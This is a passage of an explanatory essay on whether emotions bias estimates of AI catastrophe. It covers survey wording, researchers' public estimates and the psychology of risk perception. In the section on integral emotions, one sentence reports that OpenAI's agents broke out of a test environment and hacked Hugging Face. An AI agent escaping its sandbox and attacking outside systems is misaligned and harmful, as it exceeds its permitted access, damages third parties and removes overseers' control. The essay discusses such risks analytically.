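# Emotional states as a source of bias in AI catastrophe estimates

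## What AI catastrophe estimates are, and what it would mean for an emotion to bias them

An AI catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or comparably severe, permanent harm. People in the field often call it p(doom). Researchers, executives and professional forecasters have given widely varying estimates for years. Some people who have thought hard about AI put the chance well below 1%, many researchers say 5 or 10%, and a few think catastrophe close to certain.

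One popular psychological explanation for the spread in estimates is that people who give high figures are frightened or depressed, which affects what they expect, while people who give low figures can't bear the thought of catastrophe and push it away. People usually say this in passing, about someone they disagree with. But it includes empirical claims about how feelings affect judgements of probability, and psychologists have tested such claims for decades, mostly with questions unrelated to AI. Applying that research first requires clarity about what is being estimated, what "bias" means, and which feelings are at issue.

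### How much the wording matters

Two people who both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% may be estimating different outcomes. Some estimates cover only extinction, in which everyone dies, while others include disempowerment, in which people may live on but permanently lose any real say over their future. Someone who expects a powerful AI to sideline humanity rather than kill it will give a low probability of extinction but a much higher one if the question covers both.

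Estimates mean something quite different when the bar for "catastrophe" is lower. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over several rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study. "Catastrophic" there meant roughly more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If business went on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a better than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. A reader who saw only the "over 10%" figure could easily mistake it for a forecast of extinction. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic precautions, the 18 risks fell to five. The estimates therefore depended heavily on the assumption about policy, which most people who quote a p(doom) never state.

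Estimates also depend on assumptions about the speed of progress. Forecasters in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put the probability of a global AI-related catastrophe about five times higher in a world of rapid progress than in a world of slow progress. The same forecasters also estimated the probability that AI would cause a major harm event, a much milder outcome, by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster (a forecaster selected for an outstanding record on short-range questions) said 70%. In an earlier forecasting tournament, superforecasters were less pessimistic than AI experts about extinction, with a median of 0.38% compared with 3%. The participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to be wary of classifying groups as pessimists or optimists from a single question.

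### The surveys

The most useful data on question wording come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023 nearly every respondent got a general question, which asked them to assume that AI will at some point reach a high, roughly human level and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

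| Question in the 2023 survey | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

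The median in the third row is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, although failure to control AI is only one such route. Nobody's probability for the narrower question can coherently exceed their probability for the broader one. Differences between the respondents can't easily explain the doubling, because the organisers chose at random who saw which question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The last column is a reason for some caution, however. Researchers answer in round numbers, and the middle respondent was on the border between those who wrote 5% and those who wrote 10%. A difference between 47% and 51% was enough to move the median from one answer to the other, and chance alone could produce a four-point gap in samples of this size. A headline figure can therefore double because of a phrase in the question or a small chance difference in the sample, and a claim that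 a mood doubles such estimates describes an effect no bigger than this.

IFLScience noted that adding a hundred-year time limit left the typical answer at 5%. Perhaps most respondents were already thinking of dangers within that period, or perhaps they paid little attention to the limit.

A minority of respondents gave very high answers to the first of the direct questions, which pulled the mean up to 16.2%, while the median was 5%. High answers did not come only from pessimists. Among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones overall, 48% still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad one.

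Critics have objected to the wording of the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that it presupposes a risk of extinction. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation used an open question. It asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about the technology, and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, since a person can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about disinformation. The comparison shows that a stated probability is a poor guide to how much somebody worries, but the psychological explanation tends to treat the two as the same.

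Estimates depend at least as much on who answers as on what they are asked. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the organisers of a Harvard event asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. The paper attributes the gap between this and the researchers' 5% to several things: the audience had chosen to come, the question now specified "unimpeded" AI development, respondents ticked bands instead of writing numbers, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

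The AI Impacts answers date from 2023, before most of the progress that now alarms people. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Support for that policy is compatible with a wide range of probabilities, since someone who thinks the risk is 3% may find 3% intolerable. In the same month, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question, which came out at double the human median. Emotion may have biased these answers too, because the models learned from human writing and may have absorbed whatever fear or complacency shaped it.

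### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers voice fear in private but soften their language for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". According to Fortune (2026), he also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within a day or so, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*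 (2026).

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research that he saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". The Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, gives no time limit for his estimate. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), who is sceptical of all such predictions, cites about 50% with no time limit from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from another researcher if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. Some of the gravest statements contained no number. Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term",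 as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

These estimates can't go on a single scale. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years, which is a much stronger claim than a 10% answer to the AI Impacts question, which includes disempowerment and has no deadline. Restating a figure can also change it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his estimate as a better than 10% chance of destruction by 2030, which was Coxon's deadline, rather than 2036.

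Shendruk's main complaint is that the number has no data behind it and that the percentage sign makes it look scientific. Some people who give such numbers would partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, calls them a "gut feeling", according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. There are no past cases from which to calculate the chance of extinction by AI, so forecasters have to weigh arguments and partial evidence, and different people weigh them differently. This makes the psychological explanation more plausible, because feelings can influence an estimate more when no calculation determines it.

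Still, the figures were less unusual than the reaction to them suggested. Nearly half of the researchers who answered the plain AI Impacts question in 2023, when AI was far weaker, had said 10% or more. If fear explains estimates of "at least 10%", it must do so for a large part of the profession.

### Bias, noise, calibration and log-odds

Bias here means a systematic error in one direction, and it doesn't imply that the forecaster has an ulterior motive. Suppose the right probability for some event is 10%, and five forecasters say 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22%. Their average is 20%, so as a group they have an upward bias of ten percentage points. Noise is scatter with no consistent direction. If the five say 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18%, their average is exactly right, although four of them are off by at least five percentage points.

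Feelings could produce either noise or bias. A forecaster who says 15% on bad days and 7% on good ones is adding noise, and averaging over days or over people will remove much of it. Averaging will not remove a bias that everyone shares. If frightened forecasters err upward and forecasters in denial err downward by about as much, the group average will be about right even though every individual in the group is biased.

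Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who assigns a 10% probability to each of 200 events is well calibrated at that level if about 20 of them occur. If only eight occur, or 4%, she has been overestimating.

The remaining tool is a scale. A rise from 1% to 6% and a rise from 50% to 55% are both five percentage points, but the first multiplies the risk by six and the second hardly alters the picture. Log-odds deal with this. For a probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

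log-odds(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

At 5% the odds are 1 to 19 and the log-odds are −2.94. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9 and the log-odds are −2.20. Going from 5% to 10% therefore adds about 0.75 to the log-odds. The same shift takes 1% to about 2%, and 50% to about 68%. Researchers can use this scale to test whether fear moves a sceptic and a pessimist by the same amount, even though their percentages are very different. To turn the median researcher's 5% into Irving's 50%, a feeling would need to add 2.94 to the log-odds, which means multiplying the odds by 19.

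### Moods and emotions

An emotion is about something, as when a person is afraid of a dog or angry at a landlord. A mood is a lasting, diffuse feeling with no particular object. A person in a low mood may find everything dreary without being able to say why. Clinical depression usually includes a persistently low mood, along with symptoms such as loss of interest, poor sleep and trouble concentrating.

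A second distinction, based on what causes the emotion, matters more for the accusation. An incidental emotion has a cause unrelated to the question being judged, such as the sadness of a forecaster who estimates the risk from AI while their marriage is ending. An integral emotion comes from the thing being judged. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A researcher who read about it and became afraid felt integral fear. So did the colleagues whose private fears Coxon described, if he described them accurately.

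If a divorce raises somebody's estimate, the estimate is biased, because a divorce is no evidence about AI. Fear from reading about the break-in is harder to call a bias, because the break-in is evidence and the fear may be one way a person takes it in. But the person may instead count it twice, once as a fact and again as a dread that makes every other argument for danger seem stronger. Psychologists find it much easier to study incidental feelings, which come from something unrelated to the judgment, since an experimenter can induce one with a sad film and then ask about another subject. The feelings that people attribute to AI researchers are mostly integral, meaning that they come from the subject being judged. Some feelings are hard to place in either group. Years of thinking about extinction may leave a person with a low mood that is no longer about anything in particular, and the person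 may not know where it came from.

### The charge in four steps

With these terms the accusation of emotional bias comes apart into four premises.

1. The forecaster is in a certain emotional state.
2. That state shifts estimates of this kind.
3. The shift leads away from the truth.
4. Its size is known well enough to correct for.

People who make the accusation tend to argue only for the first premise, sometimes from just the tone of a post on X, and take the rest for granted, though most of the difficulty is in the rest. The second premise is a causal claim. A survey in which anxious people gave higher numbers wouldn't establish it, because the numbers might have made them anxious. The premise is also specifically about estimates of AI catastrophe. A film clip may change how students rate the danger of floods without changing the estimate of a specialist who has thought about AI for ten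 years.

The third premise, which is easy to overlook, distinguishes a bias from an influence. Suppose the best estimate anyone could reach on present evidence is 15%, and a researcher would say 5% when calm and 12% when afraid. Fear more than doubles her estimate and makes it more accurate. Calling the shift an error requires an independent reason to think the calm estimate was closer to the truth.

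A critic who can't support the fourth premise may still be right that the estimate is off, but hasn't told readers how much less to trust it. If readers know the size of the bias, they can correct for it with simple arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that fear adds 0.5 to a person's log-odds. Someone who says 20% while afraid would then have said about 13% without the fear.

The same charge can equally be made against low estimates. A forecaster may find the prospect of catastrophe unbearable, or have a career and friendships that depend on its being remote, and the wish to avoid the thought may lower their estimate. If denial takes 0.5 off the log-odds, someone who says 2% would otherwise have said a little over 3%. This charge rests on the same four premises and carries the same burden of proof. Anyone who dismisses Hubinger as frightened, on evidence they wouldn't accept for dismissing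 a sceptic as being in denial, has picked a side before looking at the evidence.

### Why nobody can score these estimates

Researchers can't test the third premise directly for extinction, because they would have to compare the estimates of frightened and calm forecasters with what happens, and nobody would be left to do so if extinction occurred. They can make such comparisons for elections, wars and economic figures, where each forecaster answers many questions and the outcomes are known within months. Permanent disempowerment might leave someone able to make the comparison, but too late for the result to be useful. An estimate with no time limit, like Nanda's as reported, can never turn out false, because the catastrophe could still come later.

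Adding a deadline to an estimate does little to make it testable. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2036 and another gives 1%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99%. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is on one hypothesis than on another, is 99 to 90, or 1.1. Ten years of waiting would therefore give only slight reason to prefer the forecaster who said 1%. Over many separate questions, such weak evidence adds up, and it can show whether the events a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Human extinction is only one question, and anyone alive to check the answer will find that it hasn't happened.

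Warnings can also change the risk they describe. If high estimates lead companies and governments to take precautions that work, the estimates will later look like false alarms, even if they were correct when people made them. A conditional estimate, such as a 70% chance of catastrophe "if nobody regulates or slows down", becomes untestable once somebody does.

The evidence about emotional bias therefore has to be indirect. Experimenters can change people's moods and see whether their risk judgements change too, which bears on the second premise. They can also see whether people in a given state do worse on questions with known answers, such as how common diseases and accidents are or how events in forecasting tournaments turned out, which bears on the third. Surveys can measure both feelings about AI and estimates of its risks, but researchers have trouble telling which came first. All these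 methods require extrapolating from what was measured to AI catastrophe estimates. The extrapolation is greatest for laboratory studies of incidental moods, which also provide the strongest evidence about cause and effect.

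## The affect heuristic: judging risk by how a thing feels

Critics who call a forecaster frightened usually mean frightened of AI, so the most relevant psychology concerns feelings about the thing a person is judging. The best-known theory of this kind is the affect heuristic, which holds that people judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. Affect can be much fainter than fear. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines it as a felt "goodness" or "badness" that a person may not consciously notice.

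Suppose someone hears the words "nuclear power" and pictures Chernobyl, or a city lit up at night. Each image carries a good or bad feeling, and together these feelings form an overall impression. The person uses this impression to judge both how dangerous nuclear power is and how useful it is, because that is quicker than working through accident rates. Someone who dislikes nuclear power therefore rates it as more dangerous and less useful than someone who likes it does.

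In reality, risks and benefits tend to go together if they are related at all, since people rarely put up with something dangerous that does them no good. But in surveys, the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they usually think it is, as we would expect if they judged both by how they feel about it.

### Two experiments and a replication

The survey pattern could also arise if people carefully weighed benefits against risks and reported the net result whichever question they were asked. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to rule this out by putting people under time pressure. They had 54 Australian psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had unlimited time, while the rest had 5.2 seconds per item, with an on-screen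 countdown. If relying on feeling is quicker than careful weighing, the hurried students should do it more.

For each item, the researchers computed the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across students. These correlations averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and about zero without it. The researchers also computed a correlation across items for each student. The difference on this measure was smaller (−0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it) and of borderline statistical significance.

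The correlation across people for a single item is the relevant one for AI estimates, because the question is why people give different numbers for the same thing. In this study it nearly vanished, at −0.12, among the unhurried students, who took about 5.5 seconds per item compared with about 4.4 for the hurried group. Earlier American research had found stronger correlations without a time limit, so this one may be unusually close to zero. Still, the study is a weak basis for claims about researchers who have argued over AI risk for years.

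The other experiment tested whether changing one judgement changes the other. In Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. Each student's paragraphs all described either high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described an almost unlimited supply of electricity without imported oil and left out accidents and waste, so it gave students no direct reason to see nuclear power as less risky.

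Average ratings mostly moved as the theory predicts. Students who read that nuclear power was low in risk lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Individual ratings followed the prediction much less consistently. A text about risk or benefit shifted the rating of that quality in the intended direction in only half of all trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

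Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment online with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the standardised changes in the two ratings correlated at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with about −0.75 in the original. The changes themselves were modest, but the correlations are high because averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the individual scatter.

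| What the text described | Rating it left out | Average change in that rating (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |

The last two rows matter for AI catastrophe estimates because they show how perceived risk changes when people learn something that isn't about risk. Praise for a technology's usefulness made it seem safer, but playing down its usefulness did not make it seem more dangerous. If anything, perceived risk fell slightly. In the original study, the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives also failed to work as predicted. So this experiment, the main causal evidence for the heuristic, gives more support to the idea that enthusiasts underrate risk than to the idea that people who dislike a technology overrate it.

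Efendic and colleagues suggest that a text about low benefits may not stir much feeling, and they cite earlier work in which photographs of flooded houses raised people's perception of risk. But the photographs also gave people information about floods, so either the feeling or the information could explain that result.

Neither version of the experiment showed that feelings produced the changes, as Efendic and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that people may instead take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", or may reason from one attribute to the other. For example, a reader who learns that a technology is very safe might infer that it benefits society more. The replication did find a slightly stronger inverse relation among Americans in a pleasant mood, so if people do judge by feel, they can do so without being in a bad mood.

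The question "How risky is nuclear power?" combines likelihood and severity, and a drop of 0.62 on a ten-point scale can't be converted into log-odds. We therefore can't use these experiments to calculate how much to correct anyone's p(doom).

### Fear that ignores the odds

The affect heuristic treats feeling as an input to judgement. By contrast, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued in *Risk as Feelings* that people respond to a danger with both a considered assessment and a feeling, and that when the two conflict, the feeling often determines what people do. Someone with a phobia of flying may know that the plane is safe and still be unable to board. The feeling depends on things that hardly affect the assessment, such as how vividly the person can picture the outcome and how soon it might happen. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people offered more for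 flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance covering death from all causes, which would include terrorism.

Feelings also respond weakly to probability. In several laboratory studies, people waited for a possible electric shock while researchers measured their heart rate and skin conductance. Stronger expected shocks produced more arousal, but the chance of getting a shock made almost no difference unless it was zero.

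In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) named the tendency to concentrate on how bad an outcome would be, and give little thought to how likely it is, when the outcome arouses strong emotion. His main evidence is an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), which asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, which are roughly sensible prices. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the median person would pay $7 at a 1% chance and $10 at a 99% chance, so the price less than doubled when the shock became 99 times as likely.

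Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker results. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, students who had read a plain description offered 173% more on average, and students who had read a gruesome one offered 81% more. The difference was in the predicted direction but wasn't statistically significant.

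In the payment experiments, the researchers told participants the probability and measured how much they would pay. The results therefore don't show that emotion biases probability estimates, which makes them easy to misapply to estimates of AI catastrophe. Sunstein likewise distinguishes probability neglect from errors that make an event seem more likely than it is. A researcher can think AI catastrophe is 2% likely, lie awake over it and leave her job. Her fear may explain why she left, although a 2% chance of everyone dying would give a calm person reason enough to leave, but it doesn't show that her estimate is too high.

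Loewenstein and colleagues don't treat feelings and considered assessments as completely separate, since they allow each to influence the other. Sunstein reports experiments in which people faced either radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, or naturally occurring radon gas, which doesn't. When the stated risk was the same, people perceived a much greater threat from the waste. The effect of outrage was about as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. These results concern people's judgements rather than their purchases, though a perceived threat still isn't a stated probability.

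AI forecasters also differ from the participants in the shock experiments in that nobody tells them the probability. A forecaster who bases her estimate on dread is relying on a feeling that may be much the same at 1% as at 20%, so her estimate probably responds too little to evidence. It would stay high after good news, just as the estimate of someone who feels nothing about AI would stay low after bad news. To show this, a critic would need a record of how the forecaster's estimates changed over time, not just a single high figure.

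### Feelings about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, applied the affect heuristic to the subject in a 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. He argued that people have little information about future technologies and so tend to judge them by overall feeling. As evidence, he cited financial analysts who expected "good" unfamiliar stocks to have both high returns and low risk. For familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk, in line with economic theory.

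He then used himself as an example. When he began thinking about AI, he expected it to bring greater benefits than any other technology, and it gave him no anxiety. After working through the problems in detail, he still expected the benefits, but the order of his worries had reversed, and the most powerful technologies now looked the most dangerous. People often accuse him of excessive gloom, but he used the affect heuristic to explain why he had once worried too little. One person's recollection can't establish which of his two views was biased. But his account fits the replication's only result on perceived risk that came out as predicted, which was that praise for benefits made risks look smaller. He also described the Oregon experiment as though all four kinds of text had worked, which the replication has since contradicted for low benefits.

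*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated short scenarios about AI's future, from medical diagnosis to AI regarding humans as a threat. In both groups, higher perceived benefit went with lower perceived risk, the familiar inverse pattern. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and they felt more positive about AI. That positive feeling could explain their low risk ratings, or their knowledge could explain both the feeling and the ratings. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. Brauner and colleagues also suggest that people may be keeping their opinions consistent with each other.

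Compared with the public, the experts also thought the scenarios were more likely to happen but less risky. This is another reason not to treat risk ratings and likelihood estimates as interchangeable.

More recent studies of emotion and AI risk have mostly involved the public and everyday uses of AI. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) ran an online experiment with 1,256 people and an AI system that gave financial advice. People who found the system more humanlike trusted its competence and warmth more, and so thought its advice less risky to follow. But a humanlike system seemed riskier to participants who knew a lot about finance. If expertise can reverse the effect for financial advice, findings about the public may not apply to people who study AI for a living.

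*Do Emotions Matter in AI?* (2026) found that emotional responses partly accounted for the link between users' perception of AI's risks and their trust in it. The study treats emotion as a response to perceived risk, so it doesn't test whether emotion changes that perception.

Stated probabilities of catastrophe have been studied less in this way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* collected them from 89 people before and after the Harvard event. Thirty-five changed their answer, 29 of them upward, and the average estimate rose by six percentage points. But an event about extinction presents arguments and can also alarm its audience, so the rise could have come from either.

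### One feeling behind many answers

If people judge AI by an overall feeling, that feeling should affect more than their final number. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger (2022) was puzzled that the climate experts who expected the worst damage and had the least faith in efforts to cut emissions were also the most opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). He had expected the reverse, since people who think the situation is desperate should be more open to desperate remedies. He guessed that each expert had a general level of gloom that shaped all their answers.

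He suspected the same of people who work on AI alignment. His essay lists nine questions that the danger depends on, including how soon human-level AI will arrive, how suddenly it will improve after that, and how hard it is to teach an AI values, to build one that accepts correction, and to design and enforce rules for AI research. He expected the answers to some pairs of questions to be correlated, though people would disagree about which pairs should be. But he argued that it would be surprising if people who gave the gloomy answer to one question tended to give it to all the others, and that this would suggest a "general factor of doom" behind their answers.

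Such a factor could have a very large effect, because small biases compound. Suppose catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and a calm forecaster gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Her overall estimate is 3%. If gloom multiplies the odds at each step by four, each 50% becomes 80% and the overall estimate rises to 33%. If cheerfulness divides the odds by four, each step falls to 20% and the overall estimate falls to 0.03%. The gloomy and cheerful estimates differ a thousandfold, although neither assumes an extreme probability at any single step. Cheerfulness distorts the overall estimate more in this example, lowering its log-odds by 4.6, while gloom raises them by 2.7.

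Heninger called the correlation a vague impression. When he checked three pairs of questions in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the answers didn't look correlated, but he discounted this because the respondents were machine-learning researchers and not safety specialists. The often-quoted median of 5% comes from the same kind of researchers, though, so his spot check is weak evidence against a general factor among them. He also thought the factor felt less like an emotional response than related biases do, because the people he had in mind had detailed arguments for their pessimism.

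Finding a correlation would do little to favour the affect heuristic over other explanations that also predict it. Answers to logically separate questions can still depend on the same third belief. Someone who expects advanced AI to act as an agent with its own aims has a reason to think that it will be hard to teach, that it will resist correction and that governments will struggle to control it. Seeing AI as a tool gives a reason to think the opposite on all three. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found roughly this division, with one cluster of respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool and another who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried respondents also tended to know the least about the concepts used in safety research. These differences in worldview and knowledge would produce correlated answers even if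 feelings played no part.

A lack of correlation between worries would not rule out bias either. Suppose people go into AI safety once their total worry passes some threshold. A safety researcher who is relaxed about one question must then be especially worried about another, or she would have chosen a different career. This selection weakens correlations among safety researchers and could hide a real general factor. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which concerns the public, argues that population averages may also hide subgroups whose worries are related in quite different ways.

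One way to better separate feeling from worldview is to find pairs of questions where a worldview predicts a gloomy answer to one and a more hopeful answer to the other. Heninger notes that Paul Christiano seems to think an early arrival of human-level AI makes a sudden jump afterwards less likely. If a forecaster accepts that reasoning but still gives the gloomier answers, early arrival and a sudden jump, their answers are harder to explain by worldview. Heninger also proposed checking whether people who are gloomy about AI are also gloomy about other fields, where beliefs about AI can't be responsible. That would detect a pessimistic temperament but miss a dislike of AI in particular.

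An experiment can instead change the feeling and measure the effect on people's judgements of risk. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three experiments on the effect of warnings about AI doom, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. If a single feeling about AI determined how people judged all its risks, frightening them about extinction should also have made them more worried about job losses and discrimination. The university reports that respondents distinguished clearly between the two kinds of danger, and that their concern about present harms stayed high after the warnings. This fits the idea that people judge these risks separately better than the idea that one feeling drives every judgement, although concern that is already high has little room to rise.

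The Oregon experiment suggests a sharper test for AI researchers. Half would read about what AI could do for medicine and science, with no mention of danger, and then all would estimate the probability of catastrophe. Those who reason as Yudkowsky came to should treat evidence of greater benefits as evidence of greater power, and so keep their estimate the same or raise it, whereas the affect heuristic predicts that they will lower it.

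## Whether an unrelated mood changes risk estimates

A passage about AI's benefits changes both what readers know and how they feel about AI, so an experiment that uses such a passage can't fully separate the effects of knowledge and feeling. Experiments on incidental feelings avoid this problem by inducing a mood unrelated to the risk. For example, a sad film teaches students nothing about floods, so if they then estimate more flood deaths than students who watched a dull film, their mood is the likely cause.

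### How experimenters induce a mood

Mood induction is any procedure that puts participants in a chosen mood before they make a judgement. Experimenters have people read a sad story, watch a film clip, listen to music, look at pictures, or write about a happy or painful event from their own lives. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024) combined film and writing in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?* One group watched a scene from *The Shining* in which a boy looks for his mother in an empty corridor, then wrote about how they would feel in his place. A control group watched a clip about the Great Barrier Reef and wrote about whether it worked as a wildlife documentary. Strictly speaking, a frightening film produces an emotion, not a mood, but the feeling is still unrelated to the question that follows.

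The methods may not work equally well. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of studies from 50 published articles. It expresses each result as a correlation, *r*, which is positive if frightened people took fewer risks or rated risks as greater.

| How experimenters induced fear | Number of results | Average *r* |
|---|---|---|
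| Still pictures | 8 | 0.33 |
| Written story | 6 | 0.32 |
| Writing about an event in one's own life | 16 | 0.18 |
| Music | 8 | 0.17 |
| Imagining a scenario | 6 | 0.11 |
| Film clip | 6 | 0.08 |

Film clips ranked last, which is surprising because earlier research had found the *Shining* scene very good at producing fear. But every method except writing about one's own life had at most four independent samples, so chance may explain much of the ranking.

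These procedures share some weaknesses. A participant who describes the worst day of her life and then rates how dangerous the world is may guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. Researchers try to prevent this by presenting the two tasks as unrelated. Some inductions also convey information. For example, a story about a fatal fire reminds readers that fires kill people.

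Masters and colleagues avoided the second problem by asking participants to value lotteries played by drawing coloured discs from a bag. A third group had watched news footage of the BSE crisis, when British beef was found to carry a fatal brain disease. The footage had no bearing on which disc would be drawn, but the videos still affected how participants valued the lotteries, though only among men. The effect was stronger for the BSE footage than for *The Shining*, and stronger when participants didn't know the odds than when they knew them to be 50-50.

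The researchers then checked whether fear explained the result. The *Shining* clip made people more afraid on average, but those who reported more fear didn't value the lotteries differently from those who reported less. For the BSE footage, no reported emotion reliably predicted the valuations. A mood induction can therefore change both mood and judgement without the change in mood causing the change in judgement.

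### Johnson and Tversky's newspaper stories

In the classic experiment on mood and risk estimates, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave students short newspaper-style reports (*Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, 1983). Some students read an upsetting account of one person's death from leukaemia, fire or murder, while others read something mundane. All of them then estimated how many people die each year from various causes, including diseases, accidents and violence.

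One death is almost no evidence about a national total, so a careful reader had no reason to change any estimate. Johnson and Tversky nevertheless expected estimates to change, and to change more for causes of death similar to the one in the story. They expected a story about leukaemia to raise the estimate for leukaemia most, the estimates for other cancers somewhat less, and the estimate for murder hardly at all. This would happen if readers took the story as evidence about a particular danger, or if it made similar deaths easier to recall.

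The estimates rose for every cause of death, and by about as much for causes unrelated to the story as for the one it described. Johnson and Tversky found that a sad story about a young man's personal troubles, with no death or danger in it, also raised the estimates. A happy story lowered them by a comparable amount. Because the estimates changed with the story's emotional tone but not with its subject, Johnson and Tversky concluded that mood was responsible.

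The rise didn't necessarily make the students less accurate. Earlier research by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate rare causes of death, such as tornadoes, and underestimate common ones, such as heart disease. A mood that raises every estimate will make the overestimates worse and the underestimates smaller.

The students were also mostly guessing, since few people know how many Americans die of leukaemia in a year. Anyone who did know would presumably have given the same figure after a sad story as after a dull one. AI researchers can't look up the probability of a catastrophe either, but they have thought about their question for much longer than a few seconds.

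### How a mood could get into an estimate

The spread to unrelated risks rules out explanations based on the story's subject, but it leaves open how a mood raises estimates. The leading theory in the early 1980s was the psychologist Gordon Bower's, in which memory is a network that links each emotion to the events that once caused it. Sadness makes sad events easier to recall, an effect known as mood-congruent recall. On this theory, someone in a low mood who tries to estimate deaths from floods will think of more floods, and worse ones, and so give a higher number.

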